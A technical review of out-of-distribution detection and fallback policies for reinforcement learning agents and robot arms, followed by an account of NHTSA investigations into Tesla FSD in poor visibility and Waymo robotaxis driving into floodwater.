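Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that an agent cannot reliably interpret a reading far outside its training, whether it is noise or a real event, and that letting the reading into the memory makes the agent's behaviour unpredictable in both cases. Their method keeps the memory stable so that a cautious response, such as pulling over, can work. They do not claim that it separates noise from real events.

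They tested this in a simulated driving scene with a novel event, giving a car accident or a blockade as examples.

| Agent | Average score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No special response | 72.17 | 100% |
| Required cautious response | 266.07 | 63.29% |
| Required response with rejection of surprising readings | 390.19 | 7.69% |

The difference between the last two rows is the paper's most direct evidence that detection can make a fallback safer. Instructing the car to pull over was not enough, because the unfamiliar scene corrupted the memory it needed to do so. The 7.69% failure rate could mean one failure in 13 attempts, but even then the true rate would probably be below 36%, well under 63.29%.

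But the experiment assumes that the car must respond cautiously, so something else has to decide that the event calls for pulling over. If the car pulls over for every large surprise, it no longer needs to tell a dirty lens from an accident, but it will also stop for harmless surprises.

A smaller set of tests used Crafter, a survival game in which the agent received six representations of the same scene. The researchers added invisible enemies, cows that attacked like zombies, and bright yellow grass. Agents that ignored the most surprising representations outscored the ordinary agent, even though the enemies were real dangers. This may be because other representations, such as a record of the agent's health, still contained useful information. Zollicoffer and colleagues consider these tests outside the main scope of their work.

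### Stopping when the world has changed

An agent can also treat surprise as a reason to stop. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, 2023) used the same KL signal to detect lasting changes in an agent's surroundings, so that the agent could halt and let an operator decide how to retrain it. They presented it at a machine learning conference in 2025, and three of them also worked on the driving study.

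Their detector needs no hand-set threshold. Let h₀ stand for a blank memory. The agent treats a reading as normal if:

KL(q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)) ≤ KL(q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)) − KL(q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x))

The left side is the usual surprise. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to the inferred state with the image alone than with neither image nor memory. In normal conditions the memory should predict the state well, so the left side should be smaller than the right.

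In the two-state example, suppose the model gives (0.5, 0.5) with neither image nor memory, and (0.8, 0.2) with the clean image alone. For the clean reading, the surprise on the left side is 0.012 and the right side is 0.262, so the agent raises no alarm. For the reading that changes the state to (0.2, 0.8), the left side is 1.36 and the right side cannot exceed 0.193, so the agent raises an alarm.

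In simple games and simulated robot tasks, the detector's false positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment, far below that of an older detector. If that rate applies to each step, frequent checks could still produce many false alarms. The detector flagged some changes at once, such as cars becoming invisible in the Atari game Freeway, but took an average of 52.6 steps to flag that one boxer in another game had lost the use of an arm. For two changes to the damping of a four-legged robot's movements, it took an average of about 90 and 113 steps, and its score distinguished changed from normal conditions hardly better than chance.

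The results also confirm that detecting a surprise does not identify its cause. The detector reacted immediately both when the researchers added strong noise to a simulated humanoid and when the cars in Freeway stopped moving. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues define novelty as a permanent change, which in principle separates it from a brief sensor error. In practice, a driver cannot rely on duration to tell them apart, because a child in the road requires a reaction within a second and mud can stay on a lens for hours.

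*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes another use for a world model's uncertainty. Its system estimates where the model's predictions are unreliable and treats those situations as possible failures. If the robot's next actions might lead to one, a backup policy steers it back towards familiar conditions. This works best when the robot can predict an unfamiliar situation before entering it, such as when it is about to pull a risky block from a Jenga tower, and helps less if the camera has already failed.

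All these methods depend on the world model's training data. In one test, an agent had always crossed a small grid world from left to right, through a door. The researchers then disabled the goal and expected the detector to react when the agent reached it. Instead, the most common cause of the first alarm was the back of the open door, which the agent had never had a reason to look at. Only 49% of the detector's judgements were correct. Training the agent from both sides of the door removed this harmless surprise and raised the figure to 91%.

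## Agents and robots with an alarm for unfamiliar situations

An alarm makes an agent safer only if it goes off while the agent can still avoid the harm. Haider and colleagues tested three detectors against that standard on a simulated robot arm trained by reinforcement learning. All three did well on the usual measure, but they often raised the alarm too late to prevent an accident or when nothing dangerous was going to happen.

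### Five steps from operating domain to fallback

Haider and colleagues propose a procedure for adding OOD detection to an agent:

1. Define the operating domain.
2. Work out how unknown events could show up in the task.
3. Choose a detector suited to those kinds of event.
4. Set the threshold.
5. Choose a fallback policy that takes over after an alarm.

A mistake at any step can make the rest useless. Engineers who expect only boxes in odd positions may choose a detector that compares positions, which will not react when a box is too heavy. If the detector is suitable but its threshold is too high, the alarm comes after the box has fallen. A fallback that opens the gripper would drop the box, which the alarm was meant to prevent.

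### Competing definitions of "unknown"

In image classification, researchers can call a picture unknown if it shows a class of object missing from training. An agent has no such list of classes. The strictest definition treats every state, transition or whole run absent from training as unknown. This allows firm guarantees, because the agent acts only where developers have already watched it, but it rules out generalisation, since the alarm would go off even if a box lay just a millimetre from the nearest position seen in training.

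Haider and colleagues therefore describe seven looser definitions, each based on a different kind of similarity to training. The examples in the table apply them to a robot arm that moves boxes.

| What developers compare with training | A change that would count as unknown |
|---|---|
| Single states | A box in a corner of the table where none had been |
| Sequences of states and actions | A strange path through familiar positions |
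| How the world responds to actions | A heavy box that rises less than predicted |
| Physical settings | More friction in a joint |
| Meaning | A cup instead of a box |
| Expected future reward | A box that has become much harder to deliver |
| The task | Throwing boxes instead of picking them up |

Some of these definitions are hard to use, because a deployed agent usually has no access to its reward and there is no general way to measure similarity of meaning. The definitions can also give different results for the same situation. A heavy box resting on the table has the same state as an ordinary box, so comparing single states reveals nothing unusual until the arm tries to lift it. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of the third kind, based on how probable each transition is.

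### A robot arm and five unfamiliar boxes

The arm in the experiment had to pick up a box and carry it to a target. Haider and colleagues trained the policy until it succeeded about 99% of the time, froze it, and ran it 100 times under each of five changes. They counted a run as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

| Change | Successful runs | Dangerous runs | Dangerous runs that stopping the arm could have prevented |
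|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box close to the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box moving at 25 cm per second | 44 | 68 | 27 |

Unlike the robot benchmarks that report only task success, this experiment recorded harm separately. With the heavy box, 18 runs failed but 30 were dangerous, so in at least 12 runs the arm dropped the box and still delivered it.

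The researchers then fitted three detectors to 100 normal runs. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the current state to the closest state in those runs. A sequence detector uses a network with memory to predict the next few states, and its score is the prediction error. The third, PEDM, uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Its score is also a prediction error, so it is similar to the surprise score in the simulated car.

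Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by labeling every step of a normal run as familiar and every step of an altered run as unfamiliar. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar step scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

For a test closer to real use, Haider and colleagues set each threshold so that about 1% of normal steps would exceed it. They also replayed every dangerous run from the same starting point, stopping the arm earlier each time, to find the last moment at which stopping would have prevented the fall. On average, this was 10 to 20 steps before the fall, depending on the change. An alarm counted as a success only if it came before that moment. The table gives averages over the five changes.

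| Measure | Nearest neighbour | Sequence | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for altered runs | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate at 95% recall | 43% | 39% | 36% |
| Dangerous runs with an alarm in time | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Harmless altered runs with an alarm | 85% | 84% | 81% |

### How the definition reverses the verdict

The reversal is clearest with the large box. The nearest-neighbour detector is close to perfect at recognising that this box differs from the training boxes, with an AUROC of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 4% at 95% recall. But it fails to identify the runs that will end in a fall. It raised an alarm in time in 83% of the dangerous runs and also raised one in every harmless run, so an alarm was weak evidence against a fall.

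The nearest-neighbour detector and PEDM tied on AUROC, but PEDM gave timely warnings in more of the dangerous runs. Its advantage was largest for the heavy box, at 43% against 10% for nearest neighbour, because only PEDM models how objects respond to the arm. When the box started near the table's edge, the nearest-neighbour detector did better, with timely warnings in 92% of dangerous runs against 75% for PEDM. But it also interrupted 86% of the harmless runs, against 52% for PEDM.

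PEDM's rates imply timely alarms in about 122 of the 198 dangerous runs, so a robot that stopped at every alarm could have avoided roughly three-fifths of the falls. It would also have stopped in about 227 of the 302 altered runs that ended without a fall. That is a real gain in safety but a large loss of useful work, and the experiment did not test whether stopping would have caused new accidents in the harmless runs.

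The fallback, stopping the arm, also limits the benefit. In 47 of the dangerous runs, it would not have helped at any point. Of these, 41 involved the moving box, which can presumably slide off the table whether or not the arm moves. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too sensitive and not very specific.

### False alarms when unfamiliar input is rare

The AUROC test used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar steps. In ordinary use nearly every step is familiar, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

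Suppose an agent makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1 in 10,000 involves unfamiliar input. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In an average hour:

- 3.6 decisions involve unfamiliar input, and the detector raises an alarm for about 3.4 of them.
- The other 35,996 decisions produce about 360 false alarms.

Only 3.4 of roughly 363 alarms are right, or 0.94%. In general, if f is the frequency of unfamiliar input:

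share of alarms that are right = (recall × f) / (recall × f + false positive rate × (1 − f))

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs were equally common, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1 in 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of its original value, for half of its alarms to be correct. The same arithmetic applies to detectors for text inputs.

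An agent that stopped at each alarm would stop every ten seconds. If the alarms went to a person instead, that person would soon learn to ignore them, including the three or four an hour that matter.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

One remedy is for the agent to act only after several consecutive alarms. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. The agent would then react to a false alarm about once every 28 hours instead of 360 times an hour.

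The rule adds a delay of at least two decisions, or 0.2 seconds at ten decisions per second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.8 metres in that time. Recall over the first three unfamiliar decisions also falls from 95% to 86% (0.95³), though the detector gets more chances if the condition lasts longer.

A rule that requires three alarms in a row will miss all unfamiliar input that comes in single, isolated decisions. It helps more when the input comes in longer stretches. Suppose the agent meets one stretch of 36 unfamiliar decisions every ten hours, such as 3.6 seconds of glare. The overall frequency is still 1 in 10,000, but the detector will almost certainly raise three alarms in a row at some point in the stretch. About three-quarters of the agent's reactions would then be justified.

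In practice, false alarms are not independent, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the detector will produce about 45 false runs of three or more every hour. That is one-eighth of the 360 single alarms, but far more than the one run every 28 hours expected if alarms were independent. Engineers have to measure how their own detector's false alarms cluster before relying on this remedy.

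### A detector with two simple statistics

Some recent work tries to make detection cheaper. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DEXTER, which calculates 794 statistics from a short window of recent values for each sensor reading. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced them with two: the average of the last ten values, and the similarity between the latest value and the nine before it. The similarity is:

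k = s × exp(−d / σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier one, and s and σ are settings. Aljaafari and colleagues set s to 1.5.

The two statistics respond to different faults. Suppose a reading is normally steady at 0, and σ² is 9. If a calibration fault shifts all ten values to 1, the average rises from 0 to 1 but the similarity stays at 1.5. If noise changes only the latest value to 1, the average rises by just 0.1, but d becomes 9 and the similarity falls to about 0.55. An isolation forest then scores the pair of statistics for each reading. The forest is a collection of random decision trees that gives a high score to points that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

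Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE on simulated control tasks. It matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with noise that was correlated from one step to the next. In one of these tests, which added light noise to the observations of a cart balancing a pole, DEEDEE had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for DEXTER and 0.55 for PEDM. DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, while PEDM took 4 minutes and DEXTER took 20.

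DEEDEE also did much worse than PEDM on some tests. When the researchers severely distorted the actions of a simulated reaching arm, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 and DEEDEE between 0.65 and 0.72. DEEDEE uses only the readings, whereas PEDM compares the result of each action with the expected result. Two statistics can be enough to detect many faults, but a developer needs to know which faults to expect before relying on them.

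### Normal scores that drift

In the DEEDEE tests, a fault began partway through each run and lasted to the end. Aljaafari and colleagues labelled the steps before the fault began as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. This way of labelling is common, but it can make a worthless detector look perfect.

A detector can get an AUROC of 1 without using any information about the fault. If its score is the number of steps since the run began, and the fault starts at step 167 of 500, every score after the fault starts is higher than every score before it. Real detectors can have a milder version of this problem, because a learned model's errors often grow during a run even if nothing is wrong.

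Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) addressed this in *OOD-RL-Bench* by running each test twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without, and comparing the scores at the same step of both runs. The stopwatch then gets an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. In their tests on a simulated lunar lander, the AUROC of one detector that measures how quickly nearby paths diverge fell from 0.901 to 0.539, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

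The fairer test also showed how much performance depends on the fault. The table gives the results of the detector with the highest AUROC for each of five faults. If no alarm went off, the delay counts as 334 steps, the length of the run after the fault began.

| Fault | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall | Average delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 steps |
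| Engine control that sticks | 0.919 | 51% | 45 steps |
| Every movement larger than normal | 0.927 | 17% | 297 steps |
| Movements that gradually grow larger | 0.869 | 49% | 326 steps |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 85% | 323 steps |

Delayed readings were hard to detect here, as they seem to have been for the simulated car. In the third row, PEDM separated faulty steps from normal ones well, but its alarm hardly ever went off before the end because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal runs. Another detector raised the alarm after 27 steps, but a developer choosing by AUROC would have picked PEDM, because the other detector's AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.899.

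*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) later extended the work to 15 detectors and six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The researchers also tested the detectors on fault-free runs, labelling the later steps as if a fault had occurred. Eight of the 15, including PEDM and the researchers' own new detector, appeared to detect a fault.

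DEEDEE's published scores cannot rule out this problem. That doesn't prove its results are inflated, since DEEDEE was not in the comparison and DEXTER, which it closely resembles, was not among the eight. But the possible error is worryingly large. In an early trial with the old labels, giving a detector information about the agent's actions seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. With the matched comparison, the gain was 0.01.

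The new detector, ACTI, estimates the probability of each transition, given the action. It compares this estimate with the normal level at that step of a run and averages over the last 20 steps. Its false positive rate at 95% recall was 12.8%, against 22.0% for PEDM, and its advantage was greatest for slight faults. Like waiting for several alarms, averaging improves detection but delays it. For medium-strength faults, lengthening the window from 1 step to 20 raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and increased the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2.

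If the event occurred 1 time in 10,000, as in the earlier example, even this detector, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 12.8%, would be right in only about one alarm in 1,350. The detector also compares each step with a normal level for that step, so it needs runs that begin in the same way and follow a similar course. A lander has such runs, unlike a delivery robot that drives around all day.

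### Predicting failures of robot arms

Many policies for robot arms now work well with new colours and backgrounds, so an unfamiliar scene does not necessarily cause a failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues therefore designed FIPER (*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, 2025), a system that raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

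FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to copy its output on observations from successful runs. The copy is accurate only for observations like those it was trained on, so FIPER uses the difference between the two outputs as the score.

Uncertainty is harder to measure, because a good policy may have several right answers. These policies generate plans partly at random, so an arm that can pass an obstacle on either side may plan to go left half the time and right half the time. FIPER draws many plans for the same observation, sorts the planned positions into bins and calculates their entropy, −Σ p × ln p, where p is the share of plans in each bin. If ten plans divide evenly between two bins, left and right, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If they scatter over ten bins, it is ln 10, or 2.30. High entropy therefore indicates that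 the policy has no clear plan, whereas a simple measure of spread would also be high for the harmless choice between left and right.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, so they needed no examples of failure. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a threshold from past scores to limit false alarms. If the developer picks a limit of 10%, at most 10% of new successful runs should raise an alarm, provided they come from the same conditions as the earlier ones. The method doesn't guarantee how many failures FIPER will catch.

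The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). The table shows how the results changed with the alarm rule and threshold type. Times are shares of the task's time limit.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Varies with time, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
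| Both scores high | Varies with time, with guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores high | Constant, with guarantee | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score high | Varies with time | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues compared the version in the first row with four other methods. Its accuracy, the average of the shares of failed and successful runs it classified correctly, was 78%. The other methods scored from 61% to 69%. One of them, from earlier work by Agia and others, checks for inconsistency between consecutive plans. It reached 68% and raised its alarms later, at 42% of the allowed time.

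Requiring both scores to be high removes many false alarms. But the best version caught more failures by giving up the statistical guarantee, and more than a third of successful runs still set it off. Even the second row's 16% is above the researchers' highest limit of 10%. Many of the test runs took place in altered conditions that the guarantee doesn't cover, so this result doesn't contradict it, but those are the conditions for which a developer would want an alarm.

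An alarm's usefulness again depends on how common failures are. If a robot fails in 5% of runs, 1,000 runs include 50 failures, and FIPER would catch about 45. It would also raise false alarms in about 332 of the 950 successful runs, so roughly one alarm in eight would signal a real failure. That might be acceptable if an alarm only makes the robot pause for a second, but not if it calls a technician.

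The results are probably better than a new user would get, for two reasons. First, Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same five tasks. Second, they defined failure as not completing the task in time, so an alarm at 30% of the allowed time counts as early even if the arm has already knocked something over. The tests measured only prediction, with no fallback, so they do not show how many failures an alarm would have prevented.

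### A mathematical limit on detection

These detectors all learn from normal or successful runs, which limits what they can learn. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) studies when a detector can learn its task in principle, building on *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022). "Learnable" means that, with enough training data, the detector's error approaches the lowest that any detector of its type could achieve. The training data contain only familiar input, but the method has to work for every kind of unfamiliar input that the assumptions allow.

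Fang and colleagues found a condition that must hold for this to be possible, and proved that in several settings it is impossible. One difficult case is overlap, where some unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones. Suppose a sensor's normal readings spread evenly from 0 to 10, and in later use half of all readings come from unfamiliar situations:

- If the unfamiliar readings lie between 11 and 12, an alarm for everything above 10 makes no mistakes.
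- If they lie between 4 and 5, the same rule misses all of them and is wrong half the time. The best rule is an alarm between 4 and 5, which is wrong only 5% of the time.

The training data are identical in both cases because they contain only normal readings, so even a million more would not help determine which rule to use. In the experiments, the heavy box is an example of overlap before the arm lifts it.

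The impossibility results depend on how permissive their assumptions are, and Fang and colleagues point out that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. If engineers know that a faulty sensor always reads above 10, the problem in the example disappears. PEDM can also avoid the overlap with the heavy box by waiting until the arm lifts it, though this delays the alarm.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the definition of "learnable". The stricter definition requires one amount of training data to be enough for every case. If the amount may differ from case to case, several of the negative results become positive. But a developer who doesn't know which case applies also doesn't know when there is enough data.

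The theory therefore rules out a detector that works for all unfamiliar input without any assumptions, but it still allows a good detector for a particular robot, because the robot's engineers can say something about how unfamiliar situations will differ from normal ones. Doing so is the second of Haider and colleagues' five steps, and it again requires engineers to think about conditions in advance.

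### Whether detection only moves the problem

One objection to adding a detector is that it only moves the problem of unforeseen conditions from the policy to the detector. Developers add the detector because they cannot foresee everything the policy will meet, yet they design and test it using the faults they can think of. The objection has some support, since the classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise for the simulated car did badly in glare, and no detector in the lunar lander tests was good at detecting delayed readings.

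The detector has an easier job than the policy. A policy trained on boxes needs a new grip to handle a sphere, while the detector only has to flag that the object isn't moving as a box would. It can learn how boxes move from normal runs, which developers can collect in any quantity, and it needs no examples of spheres. In the tests, FIPER caught most failures even though its training included no failed runs.

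A detector with blind spots can also be useful, as long as they differ from the policy's. Suppose that, among unfamiliar situations, the policy mishandles 20% and the detector misses 30%. If the errors are independent, the policy mishandles only 6% of unfamiliar situations without an alarm. If the detector misses every situation that the policy mishandles, the figure is 20%, the same as with no detector.

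It is hard to make a detector independent of the policy it monitors. FIPER measures unfamiliarity in the output of the policy's own image-processing network, which makes it quick to train and focuses it on what affects the policy. But if that network produces the same output for a glass bowl as for an empty table, the policy will reach through the bowl and the unfamiliarity score will stay low. A detector with its own camera or network would share fewer of the policy's weaknesses, but it would probably also react to more changes that don't affect the task.

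The reply works for noticing that something is unusual, but less well for judging whether it is dangerous, because that requires knowledge of conditions that nobody foresaw. A detector built without that knowledge has to flag harmless novelty as a possible threat, as PEDM did in most of the harmless runs with unfamiliar boxes. Detection thus removes part of an unknown risk of accidents but adds needless stops. Developers can at least measure how often those stops occur in ordinary use and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

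The missed alarms have still not been measured. Mittag and colleagues recommend testing detectors on families of faults that were not used to develop them, much as Mintun and colleagues recommended for image classifiers. The fallback needs the same testing, because it also has to work in conditions nobody planned for. With the moving box, 41 of the 68 falls would still have happened even if a perfect detector had stopped the arm.

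## Tesla and Waymo vehicles in glare, fog and floodwater

Cars on public roads already depend on alarms and fallbacks. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published documents on two cases in which these seem to have been inadequate. NHTSA alleges that Tesla's driver-assistance software does not detect in time that glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras. Waymo has reported that one of its driverless cars detected floodwater, slowed down and drove on.

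### Tesla's check for impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates. The driver remains responsible and must watch the road and take over when the software cannot handle a situation. FSD uses only cameras to detect what is ahead. Tesla's cars also used radar in the past, but the company began to drop it in mid-2021.

Tesla added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which checks during operation whether the cameras still have a clear enough view. It is narrower than most of the detectors that researchers have tested on simulated robots, because it detects poor visibility rather than anything unfamiliar. Its main fallback is the driver, who should take over after a warning.

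According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation, EA26002, now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which caused one death and one injury.

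The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

### What NHTSA alleges and what it has found

In poor visibility, the system allegedly fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". NHTSA has not concluded that this defect exists. In early December 2026, the investigation was still open and there had been no recall.

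NHTSA initially found that, in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency also found further crashes in Tesla's responses. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These findings suggest that the warnings came too late to be of much use. They do not establish that an earlier warning would have prevented the crashes, since a driver facing the same low sun might not have seen the vehicle ahead either.

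Tesla's own analysis gives limited support to its update. The company told NHTSA that the new version, had it been on the cars at the time, may have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. By the same account, the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both versions of the system.

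The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

### The questions NHTSA sent to Tesla

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 numbered requests, with answers due by 12 August. Many of the requests concern the same quantities that researchers measure in a detector. NHTSA wants the alarm threshold, the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, to alert the driver and to disengage. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

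The letter names two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and includes a question about how many of their training examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. This suggests both are classifiers trained on labelled images. If so, they could have the same weakness as the noise classifier in the simulated car, which did well on the noise it was trained on and badly in glare.

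NHTSA also requires Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, along with any true detections lost as a result. In 2024 the company changed its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. A less intrusive warning annoys drivers less when it is wrong, but an inattentive driver is more likely to miss it. Tesla's reasons for the change are not public.

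NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to step in. The agency therefore lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla also states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

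In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability for its cameras that it says eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results. It has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and its title is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

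No reply from Tesla to the July letter appears to have become public by early December.

### A robotaxi that detected the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, states that the car detected potentially untraversable water and "proceeded at reduced speed". Transport Topics reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas. The Miami Herald reports that the water swept the car into Salado Creek and that nobody was hurt.

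Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and on 24 April its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, all of which Waymo considers defective because they share the flawed driving system. No vehicle had to go to a garage, and Waymo, which owns the whole fleet, had applied an interim remedy to all of it by the end of 20 April.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the cars' operating domain, excluding more situations with a high risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. This did not teach the cars to handle floods. On 11 May, the agency noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and required an amended report once that remedy was ready (NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026)). No such report seems to have appeared by early December.

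Waymo did not give a cause in its filing. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the event to a decision system with no rule for stopping at water. The car may instead have had such a rule and judged the water shallow enough to cross, which would also fit what happened. Adding a rule would fix the first problem, but the second would require better depth estimates.

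### Narrowing the operating domain

Keeping cars out of dangerous conditions is the fastest remedy because it requires no retraining, but it works only if the operator detects those conditions before a car reaches them. Waymo therefore needs to detect dangerous weather across a whole city, as well as through each car's sensors, and this city-wide detection can also fail.

An empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta during a storm on 20 May. The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and that Waymo's weather monitoring relies partly on official alerts.

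The Next Web concludes that the interim remedy did not work. The evidence is incomplete, because the remedy concerned faster roads and the Atlanta car was on a city-centre street. Either way, exclusions based on forecasts left some cars exposed to floods.

Waymo responded by restricting service further. By the next day it had paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without service since late April. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported suspensions in six cities on 25 May. Service resumed in some of them within days.

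Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November, after cars had become stuck in a storm. On 23 November, it paused service before the bad weather arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company suspended rides from 4 a.m. because of forecasts of severe rain and unusually high tides. City officials had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel.

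A preventive pause removes almost all the risk to passengers and other road users, as long as the cars are off the road in time, but it also leaves riders without the service. Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week in May, and a city that relies on robotaxis would lose them in weather that makes walking least attractive.

Developers also have to decide when to widen the domain again, which can be hard. In May, Waymo suspended freeway rides because of problems in construction zones. It then released software that recognised these zones better and slowed down in them, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

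In November, California temporarily barred Waymo from freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. At the end of the month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The June software was meant to fix the cars' behavior in construction zones, but it evidently did not cover every kind of closed lane.

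### Where the two chains broke

The table lists the steps between a dangerous condition and the outcome. The Tesla column gives NHTSA's allegations, and the Waymo column gives what Waymo reported about 20 April.

| Step | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Glare, fog or airborne dust | Floodwater on a 40 mph road |
| Detection | The system misses the impaired view or recognises it late | The car detects potentially untraversable water |
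| Response | The driver gets no warning, or one just before the crash | The car slows and drives on |
| Person available to take over | A driver, who may not be paying attention | Nobody in the car |
| Status | An allegation under investigation | A defect that Waymo itself reported |

Adding sensors could help with Tesla's alleged problem. In the simulated driving experiments, a car could switch away from a blinded camera only because it had other sources to use. A car with only cameras has few alternatives when low sun shines into all the forward-facing ones. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, but these did not help in San Antonio, where the car had the relevant information and still drove on.

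Waymo's case is less clear-cut than "detection worked, response failed" suggests, because the car detected only *potentially* untraversable water. It had to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, L the harm from driving into deep water, and S the harm from stopping for shallow water. Stopping causes less expected harm when:

p × L > (1 − p) × S, which means p > S / (S + L)

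If driving into deep water is 50 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is deep exceeds about 2%. If a needless stop becomes ten times as harmful, for example because fast traffic is close behind, the car should stop only when that probability exceeds about 17%. The right response therefore depends on the road and the traffic as well as the depth of the water.

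Slowing down is sensible if it gives the car time to collect more sensor data, but the software has to decide whether to stop while the car can still stop short of the water. At 40 mph on a wet road, with braking at 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes about 40 metres. Driving slowly gives little protection once the water is deep enough to carry the car away.

### Handing over to a driver

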